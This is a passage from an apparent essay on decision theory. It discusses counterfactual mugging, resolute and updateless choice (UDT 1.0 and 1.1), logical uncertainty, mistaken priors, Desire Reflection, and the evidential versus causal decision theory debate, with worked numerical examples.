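Before the toss, she wants to be someone who pays. But suppose the coin lands heads and the predictor asks her for the $10. Paying now gets her nothing, because the $100 was on offer only on tails. If she chooses by her updated credences, she will refuse. The predictor foresees this, so she would have got nothing on tails either.

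Her beliefs are coherent throughout. Her credence in heads starts at 0.5 and goes to 1 or 0, so her expected later credence is 0.5. If she supposes that her later credence will be 1, she is supposing that the coin will land heads, so she also satisfies the full Reflection principle. Her tastes don't change, and unlike the cautious player who switched from blue to amber, she maximizes expected utility at each step.

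The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If he is right with probability $a$, whether she would pay or refuse, then paying is worth 50$a$ − 5 and refusing is worth 50(1 − $a$), so paying is the better policy whenever $a$ is above 0.55.

One commenter on Nesov's essay offers a more familiar version. A lottery van calls at your house with its last two tickets, priced at $100, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would pay him back, but another commenter points out that your continuing friendship with him gives you a separate reason to do so. That reason is absent in Nesov's case, because the predictor will never come back.

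### Why the information does harm

Let $x$ be 1 if the traveller would pay on heads and 0 if she would refuse. The value of her policy before the toss is

$$0.5 \times (-10x) + 0.5 \times 100x = 45x$$

After heads, she considers only the first term, which is highest when $x$ is 0. Here her response to heads also determines what she receives on tails, whereas at the bridge each term depended only on what she would do after one result.

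This breaks an assumption of Good's theorem, that her disposition to react to evidence does not itself affect the outcome. Free, true information can therefore leave her worse off. If she decides before the toss, she will agree to pay and expect to gain $45. If she decides after learning how the coin landed, she gets nothing. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as $45 to avoid learning the result before she decides.

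When the man from the toll company was going to tamper with her credence, she wanted to restrain her later self because its belief would be unreliable. In this case, her later self's belief that the coin landed heads is true. She wants to prevent a choice based on that belief alone, but she doesn't want to be wrong about the coin.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The three styles of planning that Ulysses illustrated give different results here. Suppose the predictor charges $20 to take part, payable before the toss.

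A naive chooser sees that the best plan is worth $45, pays the $20, and then refuses if the coin lands heads, because by then refusing looks best. She ends up $20 poorer whichever way the coin lands.

A sophisticated chooser takes her later refusal as given and plans around it. If she can't bind herself, she declines to take part and keeps her $20. If she can, she might sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refuses, as Nesov suggests. If the contract costs $5, she would expect to gain $45 − $20 − $5 = $20.

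A resolute chooser takes part, pays if the coin lands heads, and expects to gain $25 without needing a contract.

Treating one's own choice as a fact to plan around is somewhat odd. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists he is only making a prediction. White thinks the friend is evading a decision that is his to make, but also thinks people should sometimes plan for their known failings. If you expect to say something cruel to your mother on the telephone, it may be right not to call, even though you could call and be kind.

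White discusses an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that a prediction of what one is about to choose can't be a reason for choosing it, since one can still overturn the prediction. He accepts this, but notes that it covers only the choice one is making now, so the traveller can still consider, before the toss, what she would do after heads. White's own restriction, on opportunism, is that an agent shouldn't use a failing it expects in itself as an excuse to pursue interests it would have to set aside if it were better.

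In White's cases, however, the agent could recognize the later choice as a lapse. The traveller who refuses on heads may be making no mistake by her standards at that moment, so telling her to take responsibility for her future conduct doesn't settle what that conduct should be.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended resolute choice by arguing that an agent who can carry out its plans without restraints does better, by its own standards, than one who must spend resources on restraints or give up good plans. He compared a person's earlier and later selves to people who can all gain by keeping an agreement.

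The comparison works best in a symmetrical variant of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks the traveller for $10, then pays her $100 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $90 for certain, and someone who always refuses gains nothing, so each of the traveller's possible later selves has something to gain from the arrangement. In the original version, the self who sees heads only loses. As Demski notes in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), the self who gains has nothing to offer the self who pays. If McClennen's argument depends on a bargain that benefits both selves, it doesn't apply to the case Nesov described.

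The main objection to resolute choice is that it asks an agent to act against her present judgement. If the coin lands heads, the traveller is certain that paying will leave her $10 poorer and benefit nobody. She may wish she were the kind of person who pays, because such people do better on average, but it doesn't obviously follow that she has a reason to pay now. McClennen answers that someone who has adopted a plan assesses the later act as part of that plan rather than on its own. Critics who doubt that rationality requires dynamic consistency, such as DiGiovanni, can reply that the plan was a means to an end, and that following it no longer serves that end.

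Resolute choice faces a further difficulty in Nesov's own version, where the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The agent never made a plan, so a resolute chooser has nothing to carry out.

### Choosing by the prior

Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it had performed the act, while causal decision theory rates an act only by what it would cause.

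Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree. If people tend to ask for an inspection only when they have noticed something wrong with a bridge, asking may count as bad news under evidential decision theory. This is irrelevant under causal decision theory because asking does not damage the bridge. But the theories agree in the predictor case when the coin lands heads. Paying would cause the traveller to lose $10, and learning that she had paid would be news of the same loss. Both theories are normally applied with updated credences, so under both she should refuse, although under both she should have accepted a binding commitment before the toss.

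Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, tells an agent to choose the response to which it would have wanted to commit itself in advance. The agent doesn't need to have made the commitment, or even to have thought of the situation before. Write $\pi^*$ for the agent's actual policy, $\pi^*(o)$ for its response to an observation $o$, and $A_o$ for the acts open to it after that observation. In Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each response separately:

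$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a \in A_o}\; \mathbb{E}_p\bigl(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\bigr)$$

The expectation uses the prior $p$, not the credences the agent has after observing $o$. For the traveller, $o$ is "the coin landed heads and he is asking for $10". Under her prior, paying in response to $o$ has an expected value of 45, and refusing has an expected value of 0. She therefore pays, even though she knows the coin landed heads.

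A resolute chooser pays even though it thinks refusing is now the better act. An updateless agent has no such conflict, because it always judges a response by its prior. But a different form of the objection about present judgement remains, since we can still ask why an agent should judge acts by credences it no longer has.

UDT 1.0 can also fail to coordinate an agent's own responses. In an example from Demski and colleagues, the agent presses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, learns that it is in the second round, and presses a button again. In both rounds, it knows that it gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each.

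Suppose the agent's prior gives probability $r$ to its pressing red in the other round, whatever it does in this one. Pressing green is then worth 10(1 − $r$) and pressing red 5$r$, so it prefers red if $r$ is above 2/3. With $r$ = 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. If it reasons the same way in both rounds, it presses red twice, as it expected, and gets $5, half of the $10 it would have got by pressing green twice.

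Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing the whole policy together. With $\Pi$ for the set of all available policies,

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_p\bigl(u \mid \pi^*=\pi\bigr)$$

The agent now compares four policies, one for each combination of buttons, and chooses green in both rounds for $10. Demski and colleagues point out that UDT 1.0 would also choose green if the two rounds looked exactly alike, because a single response would then determine the choice in both.

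UDT 1.1 achieves this by having the agent choose its responses to all possible observations at once. A real agent can't work out all of these in one computation and has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises. The first version of UDT fits that way of working better, but each response then depends on guesses about the others.

### How much evidence to use

An updateless agent can still learn, because its policy can assign different acts to different observations. At the bridge, it crosses after a pass and stays after a fail, just as an updating agent does. Demski and colleagues explain the agreement by dividing the expected value into branches. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the agent would respond in a certain way to a particular observation, and let $o$ range over a set of observations of which exactly one will occur:

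$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \phi) = \sum_o p(o \mid \phi)\,\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \phi, o)$$

If $\phi$ affects neither the probability of each observation nor the value of the other branches, the best response under the prior is also the best response after updating. The mugging violates the second condition, because paying on heads raises the value of the tails branch from 0 to 100.

Demski and colleagues show how precisely this can apply by changing the coin. The predictor picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and lets the traveller watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. If $q$ is the chance of heads on the last toss, paying is worth 100(1 − $q$) − 10$q$, which is positive when $q$ is below 10/11. If she sees twenty practice tosses, all heads, she should then give heads a probability of 21/22.

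Whether she should pay depends on how the predictor reasons. In one version, he predicts whether she would pay on heads after seeing the same twenty tosses. Paying is then worth 100 × 1/22 − 10 × 21/22 = −5, so she should refuse. In another version, the chance that he pays her on tails equals her total probability of paying on heads, across every run of practice tosses she might have seen. Before the practice tosses, the probability of twenty heads is 1/21. A policy of refusing after that run saves her $10 with probability 1/21 × 21/22 = 1/22, or about $0.45 on average, but reduces her expected winnings on tails by 100 × 1/2 × 1/21, or about $2.38. She should therefore pay even after twenty heads.

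*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a general reason for the difference. If the predictor keeps a piece of information the same when he imagines the other outcome, learning that information cannot lower the agent's expected utility. The proof is the same as for Good's theorem, with policies in place of acts.

In that essay's example, an agent can gain $2 on one outcome if it would pay $1 on the other. Always agreeing to pay is worth $0.50 on average. But the agent may first look at a clue that indicates the outcome with 75 per cent reliability. Suppose it agrees to pay only when the clue is favourable, which happens half the time. It then gains an average of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 in those cases, or about $0.63 across all cases. The agent should therefore look, provided that the predictor keeps the clue the same when he imagines the other outcome.

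So even in a counterfactual mugging, an agent needs to disregard only the information that the predictor would vary. It should use everything else it knows to choose its policy.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic. The predictor asks for money if the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, and rewards the traveller if it is odd and she would have paid had it been even. Before anyone computes the digit, she gives odd and even a credence of 0.5 each, so the policy of paying is again worth $45. The predictor then tells her that the digit is 8 and asks for $10. Unlike the coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could never have been odd, so she would be paying for the sake of an impossible situation.

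The case also has a problem of definition. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have had to work out what she would do if it were even. Nesov suggests that the predictor could replace the part of her program that calculates the digit with the opposite answer, then run the rest. A commenter replies that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if a false statement of arithmetic were true, because the result depends on how the predictor changes the program. It is well defined what she would do if somebody told her that the digit was even, because the predictor can give her program that message.

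A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* sharpens the difficulty by supposing that the agent checks the digit before answering. If the digit is odd, the predictor can imagine her checking it and finding it even only by imagining that she made an arithmetic error.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* applies this objection to logical inductors. A logical inductor's traders may calculate the digit by many methods, some well disguised. If the predictor alters only the obvious calculations, the others will still give the true digit, and the inductor may notice that it is in a false scenario. It could then adopt a policy of paying only in such scenarios, so it would never pay in reality. Another inductor that acts identically in reality but calculates in a more obvious way might get no reward. The essay concludes that this version of the problem is unfair because it rewards agents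 for how they calculate rather than what they do.

These objections weaken the example, but the conflict can also arise without a predictor who imagines false arithmetic. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting, supposes that a less capable agent has to write a more capable one that will face the mugging. The less capable agent can't calculate the digit, so deciding whether the new agent should pay is like deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. It will therefore want the new agent to pay. But the new agent may find the digit as obvious as 1 = 1, and given what it knows, it should refuse.

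According to the notes, the more capable agent should pay in the mugging but calculate the digit when offered a direct bet. This fits the treatment of ordinary evidence. In a direct bet on the same terms, accepting without calculating is worth $45, while calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50. The direct bet's payoff doesn't depend on what the agent would do if the digit were different, so the agent has no reason to ignore the calculation.

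### Which state of ignorance to choose from

With a coin, the obvious state of ignorance from which to judge a policy is the agent's credences just before the toss. Thinking has no such obvious starting point. The new agent's author didn't know the digit, but she knew that 2 + 2 = 4. A more capable author might have calculated the digit first, found that it was even, and written an agent that refuses. The new agent's verdict would then depend on how much arithmetic its author happened to have done.

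Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, finds reasons for an agent to evaluate its policy from an earlier state of knowledge and reasons to use a later one. His example of an agent called Sandy supports the earlier one. Sandy bets on remote digits of pi with a partner who can't force her to pay, but who can predict her and offers a bet only if she would pay after losing. Once she learns that she has lost, she can rule out the possibility in which she won. If she re-evaluates her policy with this knowledge, she will refuse to pay, so nobody will bet with her. To be trusted, she must keep choosing by the credences she had before the digit was calculated.

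But it would be foolish for Sandy to stop improving her credences altogether. Her early opinions about mathematics may be very poor, and she needs at least to become certain of what she has proved and to reject contradictions. Whenever she freezes her opinions, they will leave out something she could usefully have worked out first.

Demski proposes treating the results of thinking like observations. Sandy would never change her prior, but her policy would specify what to do after each possible sequence of discoveries. Under this prior, discovering a contradiction would be a chance event. For example, a set of sentences might have a probability of 1/4 of turning out inconsistent at the first step of checking, 1/8 at the second, and so on, for a total of 1/2. In most situations she would act much as if she had updated on her discoveries, as the traveller does at the bridge.

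He admits that this model of thinking will always be very rough. Consistency is not a matter of chance, and a prior that treats it as one must assign each discovery a probability in advance.

Logical induction doesn't provide a better starting point, because a logical inductor's initial probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues therefore say that policies chosen from that state would be basically arbitrary. They hope to find a prior that would make an agent behave as if it had updated on its early thinking whenever that was advantageous.

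Demski and colleagues haven't yet found a satisfactory account of what an agent observes when it thinks. If an observation is the agent's entire state of belief at some later time, a sentence describing it will be far longer than any sentence to which the agent now assigns a credence. Sam Eisenstat has suggested a modified inductor that deals with this problem, but they still present the rest of the theory as conjecture.

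### When the prior is mistaken

It is strange to care about what would happen if a digit were odd when it is in fact even, and this leads to the main objection to updateless choice. A prior that reflects nothing about the world is just a collection of mistaken beliefs. An agent that updates can hope to correct them, but one that keeps judging its policies by the prior may follow a bad policy forever, even after it has seen that the prior was wrong. If its prior also covers mathematics, one early arithmetic error could have the same effect.

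Part of this objection is mistaken, because an updateless agent does respond to evidence and in ordinary cases acts just as an updating agent would. The problem arises when the outcome in one possibility depends on what the agent would do in another. The comments on Nesov's essay contain a simple example, a second predictor who pays $100 to anyone who would have refused the first. If the traveller might meet either predictor, and $p$ is her prior probability of meeting the second, then paying the first is worth 45(1 − $p$) and refusing him is worth 100$p$. She should refuse if $p$ is above 9/29, or about 0.31. An updateless agent with $p$ = 0.4 will refuse even after it has met the first predictor and seen no sign of the second.

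Demski makes the same point in his 2024 essay with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward people for choosing by their updated credences. Suppose an agent's prior gives Lizard World and Earth a probability of 1/2 each, and the lizards will pay it $50 if it would refuse the predictor on Earth. By the prior, refusing on Earth is worth $25 and paying is worth half of $45, or $22.50, so the agent will refuse however much evidence it collects that it is on Earth. If Lizard World were less probable, the reward would have to be larger to have this effect. At a probability of one in a thousand, it would have to exceed 999 × $45 = $44,955.

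An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broader prior contains more such possibilities. Demski concludes that claims about how updateless agents solve problems like the mugging depend on an unstated assumption that the prior already describes the problem correctly.

One of several replies in the discussion of the essay, which appeared online as *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, is that updating agents have the same problem. Someone whose prior strongly favours a god who will reward them after death for not eating apples may avoid apples all their life. Demski agrees that this is a problem but thinks it is worse for updateless agents. That seems right, since the apple-avoider is responding to a hypothesis about the world they live in and could in principle change their mind given evidence about it, whereas no evidence that an updateless agent finds on Earth reduces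 the weight it gives to the lizards.

Another reply is that strange possibilities may cancel out, because for every world that rewards refusal there may be one that punishes it. Demski accepts that he overstated his case, but doubts that the possibilities would cancel out completely. A broad prior not designed with this in mind would probably still make many of the agent's actions depend on imaginary worlds.

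A defender of updateless choice can also argue that an agent has to trust its prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. If the prior gives Lizard World significant probability, the agent has a good reason to refuse. Demski answers that an agent can consider some other beliefs more accurate than its own as long as it can't yet say what they are. Reflection describes this attitude toward one's later beliefs. The defender can reply that the agent's policy can depend on those later beliefs, so the agent will already use them when it acquires them.

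The traveller who satisfies Reflection regards her later credence in heads as more accurate than her present one. She still doesn't want her later self to choose by it, because it leaves out the tails branch, where her choice has most of its effect. She can therefore trust a later belief without wanting her later self to act on it. But her reason for overruling it is only as good as her prior estimate of what happens in the tails branch.

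Another commenter argues that an updateless agent can learn even about its own values. Suppose it is unsure whether puppies or rainbows are valuable and will find out which. It could make rainbows worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, or puppies worth 90 if puppies are. Demski replies that this works only if each hypothesis concerns the agent's own world. Suppose instead that, if rainbows are valuable, they are equally valuable in the world where the agent would have learned that puppies are, and the same holds for puppies. With even odds, the four policies have these values:

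| Policy | Only the agent's own world counts | Both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever proves worthless | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, the agent does best by making rainbows whatever answer it gets to its question, because rainbows are easier to make and the prior counts every world in which it might make them. The example depends on hypotheses that many people would find bizarre, but Demski argues that a broad prior contains such hypotheses and that it is hard to exclude them all in advance.

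Demski also considers a compromise, in which the agent judges its policies by a prior that it updates after a delay. Suppose the predictor comes back every week to ask for $10 over the same coin toss. An agent with a fixed prior will pay every week forever. An agent with a delay of a year will pay for a year, then treat the toss as settled and stop. It can still pay when a predictor tosses a new coin. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this, and some commenters see nothing wrong with paying forever, since the weekly demands are like one demand payable in instalments.

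*Open-minded updatelessness* develops a more selective approach. According to a commenter who helped formulate it, the agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when it reconsiders how to choose a prior, but not merely because it has seen how a coin landed. The traveller would then still pay after heads, but could drop Lizard World if she came to think that no sensible prior would give it much weight. The approach requires her to distinguish reasons for having had a different prior from reasons for updating the one she had. That distinction is hard to make for a digit of pi, because learning that the digit is even also shows that a better reasoner would never have given "odd" a credence of 0.5.

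## Whether later beliefs give reason to regret earlier choices

An agent that learns something new can look back on an earlier choice and wish it had chosen differently. If it can foresee that wish, it may seem to have a reason to choose differently now. Whether it does depends on which kind of regret it foresees, because the word covers at least four attitudes:

- wishing that the outcome had been better;
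- judging that the choice was wrong on the evidence one had at the time;
- judging that one should have gathered more evidence, or thought longer, before choosing;
- wishing that one had followed a different policy.

Suppose the bridge fails its inspection and the traveller stays at home. A week later, engineers take the bridge apart and find that it was sound. She has missed out on the 10 that crossing would have been worth, and she may well wish she had crossed. But she made no mistake, because after the failed inspection her credence that the bridge was sound was 0.158, which made crossing worth about −15.3. Given the same evidence, she should stay at home again. Crossing after the failed inspection would have been the wrong choice even if the bridge had held and she had gained 10.

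She could also regret not finding out more. Suppose the inspector would have charged her 1 for a report worth 3.8 to her, but she stayed at home without asking him. She should think she ought to have hired him, even if the bridge turns out to be unsound.

An agent can regret a policy without having done anything. In counterfactual mugging, a traveller who would refuse to pay on heads receives nothing on tails. Nobody has asked her for money, so she has no act to regret, but she can still wish she had been someone who would pay.

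### What foreseen regret can recommend

The traveller's best policy is to cross only if the bridge passes. She knows that under this policy there is a 6 per cent chance that she will stay off a sound bridge and an 8 per cent chance that she will cross an unsound one. In either case she will wish she had done something else. Such regret is a normal part of acting under risk, and it gives her no reason to change her policy.

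If she knew the bridge's condition, she would cross only when it was sound, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her policy has an expected utility of 3.8, so it falls short by 2.2, which is 0.06 × 10 + 0.08 × 20. "Never cross" falls short by 6 and "always cross" by 8. If regret is the amount she loses by not having known the bridge's condition, the policy with the highest expected utility also has the least expected regret.

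Things are different if she will have the same regret whatever happens. Suppose the toll company sells a permit to cross for 3 today or for 1 at the gate tomorrow. If she buys it today, she will wish she had waited either way, because waiting would have saved her 2 if the bridge passes and 3 if it fails. So she should wait.

It matters here that she will prefer the same alternative in both cases. Suppose there is no inspection, but she can cross with a rope around her waist, which is worth 8 if the bridge is sound and −1 if it isn't. Given her present credence of 0.6 that the bridge is sound, crossing with the rope has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 1 = 4.4, which is better than crossing without it (−2) or staying (0). She will wish she had left the rope behind if she later learns that the bridge was sound, and that she had stayed at home if she learns that it was unsound. Crossing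 with the rope is still the right choice, even though she is certain to wish she had done something else.

### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, gives a formal version of the test. He starts from a maxim he takes from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien": a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. Let $\mathrm{Des}_1(X)$ be how desirable X is to the agent now, all things considered, and $\mathrm{Des}_2(X)$ how desirable it will be to her later. Desire Reflection requires that

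$$\mathrm{Des}_1(X) = \mathbb{E}_1\bigl(\mathrm{Des}_2(X)\bigr)$$

This formula is the counterpart, for desires, of the rule that present credence should equal expected later credence. It handles the rope case better than the maxim does. If the traveller is going to learn the bridge's condition, the later values of using the rope are 8 and −1, and their probability-weighted average is 4.4, which equals the present value. She therefore satisfies the formula even though she is sure to wish she had done something else.

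The principle allows for changes of taste. Someone may like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow. She violates it only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch and knows that tomorrow she will want an orange for that same lunch.

Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle for his argument, that conditionalizing on evidence should not by itself produce a violation. He supports it by imagining a friend who started with your credences and utilities and has since learned more. The friend is not allowed to tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you. Surely you should take his advice, and your better-informed later self is in the same position as the friend.

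The restriction to evidence matters because later attitudes can change for other reasons. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. If she has one, she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it, and her gladness won't come from misleading evidence. Harman still thinks she should wait until she is older. Reasonable preferences depend partly on whom one loves, and the girl doesn't yet love a child who doesn't exist. Beliefs are different, according to Harman, because they can be said to aim at the truth whenever one holds them.

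Similarly, a traveller who recklessly crossed an uninspected bridge and met her future husband on the other side could be glad for the rest of her life that she crossed and still judge that crossing was a mistake. Harman accepts some reasoning from future gladness. She once decided to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad she had, and she thinks this was good reasoning. It worked because her future gladness was a sign that working was the better choice.

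### The case against evidential decision theory

Arntzenius argues that evidential decision theory violates even the weaker principle. His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. An evidential decision theorist values taking A alone at 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2.

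Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone acts on it, she sees what is in the boxes, but by then she isn't sure what she typed. Whether box A is empty or contains $10, she will hope she typed "both", because that gets her $1 more than choosing A alone. So when she chooses A alone, she knows that she will soon prefer to have chosen both.

The violation comes from how evidential decision theory weights what she might see. Let the $I_k$ be the things an agent might learn, exactly one of which is true. For an evidential decision theorist, the present desirability of act A is

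$$\mathrm{Des}_1(A) = \sum_k Cr_1(I_k \mid A)\,\mathrm{Des}_1(A \wedge I_k)$$

while the desirability she expects it to have later is

$$\mathbb{E}_1\bigl(\mathrm{Des}_2(A)\bigr) = \sum_k Cr_1(I_k)\,\mathrm{Des}_1(A \wedge I_k)$$

The two are equal if choosing A is no evidence about which $I_k$ is true. They are equal in the bridge case, because the traveller's plan to cross is no evidence about what the inspector will report. But if Mary chooses box A alone, that is strong evidence that she will see $10 in it.

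A causal decision theorist weights the possible contents of the box by her credences in them, whatever she plans to do. Conditionalizing leaves the average of those credences unchanged, so the average value of each act also stays the same. Arntzenius shows that she satisfies the weaker principle if the situation and the act together determine the outcome. If they determine only its chance, the result holds for any evidence she could get before acting.

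His baseball case shows how much the violation can cost. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox, and before each game Mary must bet on one of the two teams. Her winnings and losses, in dollars, are:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +1 | −2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | +2 | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.70 |

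Suppose the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and an evidential decision theorist prefers to bet on the Yankees. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If he says she will win, betting on the Red Sox is worth $2 to her and betting on the Yankees $1. If he says she will lose, betting on the Red Sox costs her $1 and betting on the Yankees $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox either way and loses an average of $0.70 a game, whereas betting on the Yankees would gain her an average of $0.70. She knows all this beforehand, so she would pay up to $1.40 a game for earplugs to avoid hearing the prediction.

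A causal decision theorist who ignores the announcement and bets on the Yankees gains $0.70 a game. Arntzenius gets this result by assuming that she has no credence about which bet she will place. Without that assumption, she may have trouble too. If she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should infer that the Red Sox will win, and want to switch. But once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win.

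In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow says David Lewis thought such cases were much more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Gallow himself argues that they raise no new problems for causal decision theory.

### Replies for the evidential side

Arntzenius uses the baseball case to answer the argument that evidential decision theorists do better in Newcomb's problem. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defended that argument in 2012, claiming that if everyone knows that taking one box brings higher returns on average, then it is rational to take one box. In the baseball case, however, evidential decision theorists do worse on average.

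Ahmed replied in a 2014 book, which Schwarz discusses in *Why ain'cha rich?*, that we should judge what is foreseeable by the agent's evidence when she chooses. Once Mary knows that she will win, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees, so she isn't choosing the foreseeably worse bet. Schwarz objects that this standard already assumes evidential decision theory, because it uses probabilities conditional on the act to determine what to expect. He prefers to compare people who face the same facts outside their control, which favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he admits having no neutral defence of this standard either, and concludes that arguments from average returns always beg the question.

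Ahmed's reply also doesn't remove the reversal. It explains why Mary's bet is reasonable after the announcement, but she still prefers the opposite bet beforehand. *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* argues that the mistake is to assume the prediction would also have held for the bet she doesn't place. If the Yankees are going to win, and Mary would bet on them after hearing that she will win, the predictor can truthfully tell her that she will win. This is a good reason to adopt a policy of always betting on the Yankees. But it doesn't help Mary if she evaluates each bet only after the announcement, because she is then certain of winning whichever team she chooses.

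Another reply is that an agent can violate Desire Reflection without being at fault. Schwarz's *Desire Reflection* gives an example in which Mary can buy a $1 lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, she still has a 0.0001 chance of winning through an administrative error. Buying is worth $499 and not buying about $0.10, so she buys. Later, having forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. If she won, she will hope she didn't buy one, since she would then have $1,000 instead of $999. If she lost, she will also hope she didn't, since she would have saved $1. She could be certain of this when she bought the ticket, and she was still right to buy it.

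Schwarz shows that a different principle, closer to van Fraassen's, does hold for agents who update rationally:

$$\mathrm{Des}_1\bigl(A \mid \mathrm{Des}_2(A)=x\bigr) = x$$

For example, if Mary supposes that she doesn't buy a ticket and will later value not buying at $1,000, she is supposing that she wins without a ticket, which is worth $1,000 to her now. For credences, a principle of this form implies that present credence equals expected later credence. For evidential desirabilities, it doesn't imply the corresponding equality, because an act's present desirability is an average weighted by probabilities conditional on the act.

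The lottery case weakens Arntzenius's argument by showing that hoping to learn one did something else differs from judging that one should have done it. If Mary wins, she would welcome the news that she hadn't bought a ticket, but she almost certainly won because she bought one. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz therefore restates the test in terms of what is worth choosing. If you prefer A to B on every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. He finds this principle persuasive, and it supports taking both boxes.

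Ahmed has a counterexample to this version too. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle. He should buy armour, because it greatly improves his chance of survival. But suppose a time traveller tells him whether he will survive. Armour then seems a waste of money if he will die, and unnecessary if he will live. Schwarz answers that a soldier who hears that he will die and then decides against armour can hardly be content with that decision, since he should expect to die of a wound that armour would probably have prevented. Schwarz expects intuitions here to divide as they do over Newcomb's problem, so the example is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

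*Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a case that is harder to dismiss. Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. The first wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first bet is $9 better whether or not P is true, so causal decision theory recommends it. But here she is certain to lose the first bet if she takes it, and certain to win the second if she takes that instead. The test is therefore uncontroversial only when the agent's choice is not evidence about the facts that determine the outcome, as in the bridge and permit cases.

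### Regret that begins with the decision

Causal decision theory can also recommend an act that the agent foresees regretting, because deciding can itself provide evidence. Arntzenius takes an example from Andy Egan in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it would be 0.9 if he pressed and 0 if he didn't.

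Pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so he decides to press. But the decision raises his credence that he is a psychopath to 0.9, and pressing is now worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. If he decides not to press, his credence falls to 0 and pressing is worth 10. He regrets either decision as soon as he makes it. Briggs notes in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* (2010) that evidential decision theory seems to do better with examples like this one.

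In Arntzenius's solution, Johnny gradually adjusts his credence that he will press until he has no reason to adjust it further. He stops at about 0.10, because his credence that he is a psychopath is then about 0.09 and both acts are worth 0. Arntzenius concedes that this is odd, since the theory now evaluates Johnny's credences about what he will do, not his acts. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many such cases the solution depends on miscalculating expected utility.

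Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives less weight to regret. He thinks the agent should use all the available information about what her acts would cause before she commits herself, and may then rationally choose something she knows she will regret. This seems the better view of Johnny's case, because if he will regret either decision, the prospect of regret can't help him choose between them.

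### After the coin lands heads

Suppose the traveller has signed a contract that forces her to pay in counterfactual mugging, and the coin lands heads.

After the coin lands heads, she arguably regrets signing. She is now certain that refusing would have left her $10 better off, and she would give up almost that much to be released from the contract. But she foresaw this regret in only one of the two outcomes, and on tails she would have been delighted with the contract. It is worth −$10 to her after heads and $100 after tails, which average $45, its value to her before the toss. Signing therefore satisfies Desire Reflection. Like someone who took a good bet and lost, she can wish the coin had landed tails without thinking that she should have refused to sign.

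The other answer is that she has nothing to regret, because she still endorses the policy that cost her $10. An updateless agent takes this view. It may wish the coin had landed differently, but it doesn't regret being an agent that pays, because the policy is still worth $45 by its prior.

On both answers, the traveller was right to sign the contract before the toss. They differ over whether she should tear it up if she now gets the chance. Appealing to regret doesn't resolve this, because we can't say whether she would regret paying until we decide whether she should judge the payment by her updated credences or by her prior.

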